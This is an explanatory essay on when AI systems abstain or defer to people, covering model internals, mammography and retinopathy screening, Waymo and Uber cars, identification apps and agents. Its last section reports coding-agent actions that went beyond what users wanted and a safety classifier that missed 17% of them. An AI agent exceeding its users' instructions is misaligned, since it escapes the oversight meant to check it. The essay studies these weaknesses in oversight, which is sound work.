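A model may contain the information that it should abstain and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, mixing ordinary questions with ones that have no available answer, for example because a necessary document is missing. Just before a model starts its reply, they calculate the margin

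Δ = (top score of any word that begins an answer) − (top score of any word that begins an abstention)

A margin of 0 or more means the model is about to answer. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still 0 or more on 27% of them.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of a model's components, typically about 5%. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

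When the team strengthened the abstaining components by multiplying their output by a factor of up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. At factors of 100 and 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions, at nearly the same rate. These factors apply to signals inside the network. The team did not tell the models about a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to one.

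Raising the factor from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, mostly because each layer rescales the signals it receives. Once one component is far stronger than the rest, making it ten times stronger has little effect. It is more surprising that the models still answered some unanswerable questions at these strengths. In contrast, strengthening the answering components by a factor of 10 almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.

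The team had more success with a small separate network that takes the same components as input and decides whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than decisions based on the sign of the margin, and it wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The study doesn't cover false answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birthday.

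### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also include the penalty for an error in training. TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as in AA-Omniscience. Alternatively, developers can leave the model unchanged and apply a confidence threshold to its answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two at equal coverage, because a model can always reduce its errors by answering less. They split the selective risk r at coverage c into parts:

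r = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of the declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an abstention method then has it answer only 700. If D is 0.84, the model originally got 252 of the 300 declined questions wrong, which leaves 148 errors among the 700 it answers. If A is 0.05, training has also corrected a net 35 of those answers, so 113 errors remain and the selective risk is 113/700, or about 16%.

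Across three open models and three sets of questions, TruthRL had an average D of 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. A threshold on the probability that the model gave its own words had an average D of only 59.5%. TruthRL was therefore better than the probability threshold at choosing when to abstain, but no better than the semantic entropy threshold. Its remaining advantage was an average A of 5.1%, because it had learned to answer better. With TruthRL or the semantic entropy threshold, the original model would have answered about one in six of the declined questions correctly.

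Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and afterwards added a threshold on a confidence score computed by a small predictor from the model's internal signals. At equal coverage, the selective risk of this approach was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention-training methods.

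The new approach has only a small lead over TruthRL and won just 17 of 27 comparisons. Its larger advantage is that anyone can quickly adjust its coverage by changing a threshold, while TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the team retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Similarly, image classifiers that were trained normally and then adjusted for costs often beat those trained with the costs built in.

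### A birthday and a drug dose

All these schemes apply the same penalty to every wrong answer within a given test or training run. In AA-Omniscience, a wrong drug dose and a wrong birthday would each lose one point. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and the penalties that reflect the real consequences are 1 for a wrong birthday and 999 for a wrong dose. The confidence targets should then be 50% for the birthday and 99.9% for the dose. A model that is 95% sure of both would maximise its expected AA-Omniscience score by giving both answers. Under the realistic penalties, giving the birthday has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and giving the dose has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 999 = −49.

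Setting a separate target for each question would help, but how bad an error is can also depend on which wrong answer the model gives. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an elevator's capacity limit, where too high a figure is especially dangerous. Similarly, with an expert available, the mushroom app needed 99.95% confidence to answer "edible" but only 50% to answer "poisonous", so no single target suits the question "Can I eat this?"

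In the 2025 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues call penalties based on real-world harm impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. OpenAI's published rules for its models also give no numbers, and only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues' objection to exact costs is fair, but a benchmark could use rough ones, as SnakeCLEF did with four costs for 1,784 species. The benchmark could sort its questions into a few levels of severity and state a target for each, perhaps 50% for trivia and 99.9% for doses.

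Testing the highest level would take many questions. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a model's dosage answers are wrong, a tester would need about 3,000 answers without an error, half the number of questions in the original AA-Omniscience.

Two other tests on Artificial Analysis' list come closer to grading by harm. OpenAI's HealthBench uses criteria that physicians wrote to grade 5,000 health conversations, on subjects from emergency referrals to global health. Such criteria let doctors specify what matters in a particular case, which a count of right and wrong answers can't do. But if a grader just adds up the points for each criterion, several minor merits can offset a dangerous omission.

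The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, is stricter. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. However, the lowest possible score is still zero, the same as for submitting nothing. A model with low confidence in its work therefore can't lower its score by submitting it, although a client who relied on that work could lose a case.

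## Abstention in medical screening

The largest tests of abstention on real patients have been in breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, although radiologists are in short supply. Only about six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so software that could reliably recognise healthy scans would save a great deal of work. Biopsies and later diagnoses show who had cancer, so researchers can check whether the software left the right scans to the radiologists.

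### Leaving doubtful scans unlabelled

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023. The sites used software from the Berlin company Vara, which employs some of the study's authors. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, labels the least suspicious scans "normal". Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, selects the most suspicious scans for an alert. The software abstains on the rest, leaving them unlabelled.

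Two radiologists read every scan, whatever its label. The alert appears only after a radiologist has judged the scan unsuspicious. It marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

| Software's output | Share of scans | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
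| No label | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
| Alert | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

The developers had set the thresholds on older German scans so that the software would tag about 60% as normal and raise alerts on 1.5%. They therefore chose coverage of about 61.5% instead of assigning a penalty to abstaining.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. As a result, they recalled 541 women for further tests, 204 of whom had cancer. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal, or about 1 in 7,700, compared with about 1 in 64 among the scans without that tag.

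Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and in some women would never have caused harm.

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the software. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical method that gives most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Without the correction, the detection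 rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on the correction. The result held up under several other methods of analysis.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers, but it would have avoided recalling 1,885 women in whom doctors found no cancer and saved about 310,000 readings, at two per scan. That is about 94 fewer needless recalls and 15,500 fewer readings for each missed cancer. A health service could use these figures to decide whether to leave such scans unread, but it would also have to judge how much harm a delayed diagnosis does, since many of the 20 cancers would have been found later.

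### Sending risky scans to two readers

The Swedish trial MASAI instead used software to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported early results for about 80,000 women. The table shows the results for the half whose scans went through the software.

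| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | 0 |

Radiologists found 244 cancers with the software and 203 without it, and the software reduced the number of readings by 44%. The share of women recalled without having cancer was 1.5% in both groups.

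MASAI's software routed scans by risk rather than by uncertainty. It scored almost every scan, including doubtful ones, and a radiologist always made the decision. The only abstentions were the 306 scans (0.8%) that the software failed to process. If it had abstained only when it was uncertain, a scan that almost certainly showed cancer would not have needed a second reader.

The two rules would select many of the same scans, because cancer is rare. Even among the 490 women with the highest scores, only 28% had a cancer that the radiologists found. A higher score therefore usually meant both a higher risk of cancer and more doubt about the right answer. For a common disease, the two rules could select very different patients.

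To gauge how many cancers radiologists missed at screening, researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final figures for all 105,934 women who entered the trial.

| Measure | With software | Without software |
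|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the software prevents interval cancers. Even in a trial of this size, there were only about 82 interval cancers in the group screened with the software and 93 in the other.

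MASAI provides stronger evidence than PRAIM because its researchers assigned women to groups at random. PRAIM's researchers left interval cancers to a later follow-up. But MASAI took place at a single centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one make of X-ray machine.

Risk scores are also much better at identifying the cancers that radiologists find than the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a mammography program on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one radiologist read their scans. A second reader might not have helped all of them, because some of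 these cancers aren't visible on the screening scan.

Thresholds that work in one place may also need adjusting in another. In PRAIM they still worked fairly well, and the software tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software needed new thresholds because the data had changed when researchers ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care.

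### Photographs too poor to grade

In Thailand, Google tested software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photograph the patient's retinas. A specialist elsewhere used to examine the pictures, which could take up to ten weeks, but the software could give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software.

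The software abstained when a photograph was too poor to grade, for example because it was blurred or had dark areas. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

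Thailand also had few specialists to see these patients. According to the article, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of the people with diabetes, or 2.7 million, each year. If one in five of those screened needed a visit because of a poor photograph, each specialist would have 2,700 extra appointments a year.

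During the study, Google's team began having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of automatically sending those patients to an ophthalmologist. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that this helped ensure that referrals were necessary and reduced needless travel, missed work and anxiety. The software could keep rejecting the same photographs, but each rejection was now much less of a burden on the patient.

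A related study in Thailand shows why researchers should report abstentions separately. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* found that 2,412 of 7,651 patients, or 31.5%, needed a referral. This figure combines patients with signs of eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. A health ministry couldn't tell from it how many referrals were due to abstention, or how many it could avoid by buying better cameras.

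The share of ungradable photographs can vary greatly between clinics. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on a later study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics used a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The patients may also have differed. Retinal photography is supposed to help primary care clinics that have no eye doctor, but those clinics are the least able to deal with a rejected image on the spot.

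### The person who receives the case

Most calculations of what abstention can achieve assume that people are as accurate on the cases a program passes to them as they were before the program existed. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal.

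Their program gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal. It deferred to a person when the score s satisfied

θ₁ ≤ s ≤ θ₂

The researchers chose the two limits by trying many pairs on past photographs, using labels volunteers had already given, and looking for the pair with the highest combined accuracy that didn't defer too often. On these photographs, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the program 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have given 99.4% accuracy.

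With the chosen limits, the program deferred about 1% of photographs. It was right on 97.8% of the others but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. Having people review only the deferred photographs would reduce their work on a month's photographs from about 302 hours to 3.

In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred photographs, half of which the program had classified correctly. For each photograph, they learned that the program had deferred, saw its prediction, got both pieces of information, or got neither. The table shows how often they were right. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from the researchers' published averages.

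| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | 59% |

Telling people that the program had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Showing the prediction made people less accurate. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the program had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. If these effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only if the program was right on more than 63% of the photographs it deferred. It was right on 57.7% of them, so showing the prediction would lower people's accuracy by about 0.7 points. A program usually defers the cases on which it is least reliable,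 so its predictions on those cases are a poor guide.

People also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the program. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly, but did no better than guessing on those it had misclassified (50.5%). A fallback's overall accuracy can therefore be much higher than its accuracy on deferred cases.

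The participants were members of the public looking at wildlife, so the exact figures don't apply to radiologists. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew that the program had deferred, although the other effects differed somewhat. Bondi and colleagues expect the results to vary with the task and people's expertise. They also cite an experiment in which incorrect advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

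PRAIM's software avoided part of this problem by holding back its alert until the radiologist had made a judgement. It never showed a prediction for the scans it left unlabelled. But radiologists could see which scans were tagged "normal", so a missing tag still gave them some information. They spent about twice as long on unlabelled scans as on those tagged normal, perhaps because the scans were harder or because the missing tag made them look more carefully.

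Lång and colleagues showed MASAI's radiologists the risk score from the start, expecting a low score to reduce false alarms and a high score to reduce missed cancers. They found no increase in false positives, but warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software over time.

CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, uses learning to defer on medical images, with a clinician as the expert. On a large set of past British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without changing the rate of missed cancers. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, and the test did not send deferred cases to clinicians during their work. Clinicians who know that a program has deferred might decide differently, as the people in the Serengeti experiment did.

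### Separating abstention from the classifier

PRAIM and MASAI both compared radiologists with and without software. To measure what abstention adds, researchers would have to compare software that can abstain with the same software forced to label every scan. Neither study did this, so their good results can't be credited to abstention alone.

In PRAIM, most of the extra cancers were probably found because of the software's alerts, which are confident answers rather than abstentions. Radiologists found 204 cancers after an alert, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the estimated benefit was 1.0 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because only the second figure includes the statistical correction. A program that raised alerts without ever tagging a scan normal might have found nearly as many cancers.

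An earlier mammogram study by Christian Leibig and colleagues provides more direct evidence. As Eisemann and colleagues describe it, software that labelled the clear scans and left the uncertain ones to radiologists did better than either the software or the radiologists alone. The comparison with the software alone supports abstention itself, because there the software had to decide on the uncertain scans too. Like CoDoC's test, though, the study used past scans, so it couldn't show how radiologists would react to receiving only the uncertain ones.

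The field studies show how much the burden of an abstention depends on the fallback. PRAIM's software abstained on 39% of scans, almost twice the share of images that Google's software rejected in Thailand, yet these abstentions caused patients no extra trouble because two radiologists were going to read the scans anyway. In Thailand, an abstention could make a patient miss a day's work. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of the burden that a classifier's abstentions impose. If radiologists in PRAIM's screening programme stopped reading the scans tagged normal, each abstention would require paying for two readings that a "normal" tag would have saved.

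A trial could isolate the effect of abstention by giving two groups of radiologists the same software, set to abstain on doubtful scans in one group and to label them in the other. Radiologists would still read every scan, so that no woman depended on a forced guess. The trial would probably have to be very large, because the two versions of the software would probably differ by less than the 20% increase in interval cancers that MASAI was designed to rule out. MASAI's researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of doing so.

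## Abstention in driverless cars and everyday software

A driverless car that abstains usually stops and waits for a person to help. This wastes a minute on a quiet street, but someone could die if the car blocks an ambulance, so the safety of abstaining depends on where the car stops and how soon help arrives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, faced a severe test of abstention on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

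### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

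Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Lights began to fail around noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual number, the staff fell behind, and some cars stood still at intersections. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up efforts to park its cars or recall them to depots. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The 1,593 stops may include cars held up by ordinary congestion, so the total isn't a count of unanswered requests.

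*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. It concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

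The hotline was a second fallback for cases that remote assistance hadn't resolved, but both slowed down at the same time. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said that the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

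### How sensible requests overwhelm the staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance workers are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The rate of help requests from the cars is not public. For his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their rates, and all of them refused to answer. The request rates in the following example are therefore invented.

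Suppose each car requests help about once an hour, and each request takes one worker a minute to answer. The fleet then makes about 50 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 70. If the requests are independent, the number in a given minute typically differs from the average by about 7 (√50), so 20 spare workers are plenty. By the standard formula for such queues, only about one request in 200 has to wait.

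Now suppose a power cut affects 600 of the cars, and each of them begins to ask after every ten minutes of driving. Those cars make 60 requests a minute and the other 2,400 make 40, for a total of 100. The staff can still answer only 70, so a backlog builds up. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer can't send another request. If W is the wait in minutes before a worker is free, the queue settles when

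600/(10 + W + 1) + 2,400/(60 + W + 1) = 70

The left-hand side is the number of requests per minute, and the 1 is the minute it takes to answer each one. The solution is a wait of about six and a half minutes, with 43% of the cars in the power cut standing still at any moment. If the staff answer requests in order of arrival, cars in other cities wait just as long, even though their traffic lights are working.

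Chow's rule takes the cost of abstaining as given, but here that cost depends on how many other cars are abstaining. Suppose a minute at a standstill costs 1 and a crash costs 100,000. On an ordinary day, asking costs about 1, so it is worthwhile if the answer lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 100,000. During the power cut, asking costs about 7.4, which raises the threshold to 7.4 in 100,000, so a car that still uses the ordinary threshold will ask too often.

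Even the higher threshold is too low, because each request also delays the ones behind it. One extra request at the start of an hour-long backlog makes about 4,200 later requests wait 1/70 of a minute longer, which adds up to an hour of standstill for other cars at most. In the real power cut, some stopped cars also blocked others. Staff might therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology.

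The company can add staff or reduce requests, and it says it has done some of both. According to Waymo's filing, the company can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. A Waymo director told the March hearing that the company can increase the supply of remote assistance, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* In the example, cutting the affected cars' requests by two-thirds would reduce the total to 60 a minute, which 70 workers can handle. Handling the full surge with extra staff instead would take at least 30 more people, all available at once.

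Marking power cuts doesn't help with other emergencies, such as crowds and storms, which can also affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) described gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks. The mayor wrote that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers had reportedly not worked as designed. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service again in November, after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

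California tightened its rules in April 2026, and companies must now respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, while local officials can electronically order cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and say whether several got stuck at the same time. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a car counts as stuck only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that blocks a street for ten minutes while waiting for an answer and then drives on apparently doesn't count. Under that definition, over 96% of the long stops in December would have gone unreported.

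### When the person gives the wrong answer

A prompt reply from a remote worker can still be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

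Waymo says that its cars can reject a remote worker's advice, but this one followed it. A safer design would treat the answer as evidence and weigh it against the costs. Suppose the car had estimated a 70% chance that the signals were active, and remote workers give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance would still be

(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 2.3%

If passing a loading school bus is 10,000 times as bad as waiting another minute, the expected cost of driving on is 230 times that of waiting. The car should wait or ask a second person.

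### Uber's one-second delay

Waymo's confirmation requests make sense if standing still does little harm. Uber's engineers were more worried about braking for no reason. In March 2018 one of the company's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB report on the crash describes a feature called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency that required very hard or abrupt braking, it held off braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator in the driver's seat could take over. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres to avoid a danger that didn't exist.

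Needless braking can cause harm. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though sudden braking may not have caused all of these. If braking would prevent the collision, the two-class threshold for braking is again F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a needless emergency stop and M is the cost of failing to brake for a person.

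Suppose false alarms happen once every 10 hours of driving and real emergencies once every 10,000 hours. Only 1 alarm in 1,001 is then real, so braking at every alarm is worthwhile only if hitting somebody is more than 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. Most people would say it is. But test drivers and engineers would experience false alarms far more often than real emergencies, which could easily lead them to overestimate F.

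The delay was in effect a one-second abstention, with the operator as the fallback. The table shows what the software did before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no collision |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and vehicle | Predicted no collision |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
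| 1.2 | Bicycle | Detected an emergency and began the delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements and so couldn't predict her path. A car should avoid hitting a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, so a program that grouped these classes by the harm of hitting them could have kept tracking her as something to avoid when the label changed.

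When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, and it hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at less than 20 mph if it had braked at its maximum permitted strength as soon as it detected the emergency. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so removing only the delay would have lowered the speed to about 35 mph. The delay was one of several design choices that favoured a smooth ride over a sudden stop.

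The design depended on an attentive operator, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to the NTSB summary, her distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks was one of the contributing factors. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so emergencies there were probably rare, which makes it hard for anyone to stay alert. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision.

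### Mushroom and species apps

A phone identification app usually has no staff to review doubtful cases, so they go back to the user. In 2023 Sarah Hodgson and colleagues published a test of three such apps in *Clinical Toxicology*, using photographs of 78 mushroom specimens from Australia. The most accurate app, Picture Mushroom, correctly identified 49% of the specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. iNaturalist's app recognised only 27% of the death caps. These percentages don't measure how dangerous the errors were, because failing to name a death cap does little harm if the app gives no answer or names another poisonous species.

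iNaturalist also offers Seek, which identifies plants, animals and fungi through a phone's camera. If Seek can't settle on a species, it can give a broader group, such as a genus or family. For somebody on a nature walk this is a good fallback, since they still learn something and can try again from another angle. For a forager it is riskier. Someone who hopes to eat a mushroom may take the name of a genus that contains edible species as encouragement.

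The risk of such behaviour affects when an app should abstain. In the earlier calculation, the mushroom app sent doubtful mushrooms to an expert at a cost of 0.5, and abstaining was best up to a 50% chance of poison. Suppose that one user in ten ignores the advice and eats the mushroom anyway, but that everyone throws away a mushroom labelled "poisonous". At a 3% chance of poison, abstaining then costs 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.45, while answering "poisonous" costs 0.97. Abstaining is now best only up to about a 0.5% chance of poison, above which the app should answer "poisonous".

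Removing a label altogether, as Google Photos did with "gorilla", is a crude form of abstention, and it hides the abstention from the user. A search returns nothing whether the label has been removed or the user has no such pictures, so people may not realise that they need to look through their photos themselves.

The makers of the mushroom app could remove the label "edible" and send those mushrooms to an expert instead. Of the 10,000 mushrooms in the earlier example, 6,000 had only a 0.01% chance of being poisonous. Answering "edible" for these has an expected cost of 0.1 each, compared with 0.5 for an expert. Removing the label would leave users worse off by the equivalent of 2,400 lost meals, even counting the poisonings it prevents. Removing "death cap" would be worse, because the app would give death caps the name of the next most likely species, which might be edible.

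### AI agents that pass cases to staff

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching records and writing a report. Companies can let an agent handle the clear cases and pass the rest to staff. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review this takes. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and a separate rule determines which verdicts a clinician should check.

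Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To qualify for a target of 76% with human help, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. On 1,000 cases, that is 96 more reviews for GPT-5.4. If each review takes ten minutes, clinicians would spend 16 more hours with the slightly more accurate model.

The target is also modest, since a system that only just meets it still gets 24% of its cases wrong. Reviewing 39% of cases seems like a lot for such a small improvement. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, checking a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. Some of the gap between 12% and 39% probably comes from the margin needed to show statistically that a system meets the target. Reviewers' mistakes could also contribute. The gap could also grow when an agent states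 the same confidence for many cases, because the rule must then send all of them to review or none.

This reliability target counts all failures equally, but Chatrath and colleagues allow users to add a separate limit on tail risk, such as the average loss in the worst cases. To set this limit, an organisation has to specify how bad each failure is.

Coding agents can interrupt people much more often, because they may ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so users weren't necessarily careless to approve them. But someone who almost always approves has little reason to read the next request closely, much as Uber's operator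 had little reason to expect an emergency.

Anthropic's remedy was an optional mode in which a classifier decides which actions to block, so that users see fewer approval requests. In the company's test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Whether the mode is safer than asking the user depends on how many of those actions a tired user would have approved.

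If reviewers get tired, sending them more cases can let more errors through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. One rule sends 100 decisions to a reviewer, including 15 of the wrong ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors. That leaves 6.5 errors on average, including the five that the reviewer never saw. A more cautious rule sends 500 decisions, including 19 of the wrong ones, but the reviewer now catches only half of the errors, which leaves 10.5. The second rule leaves fewer errors than the first only if the reviewer catches more than 71% of the errors among the 500 decisions. A company can estimate this catch rate by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.
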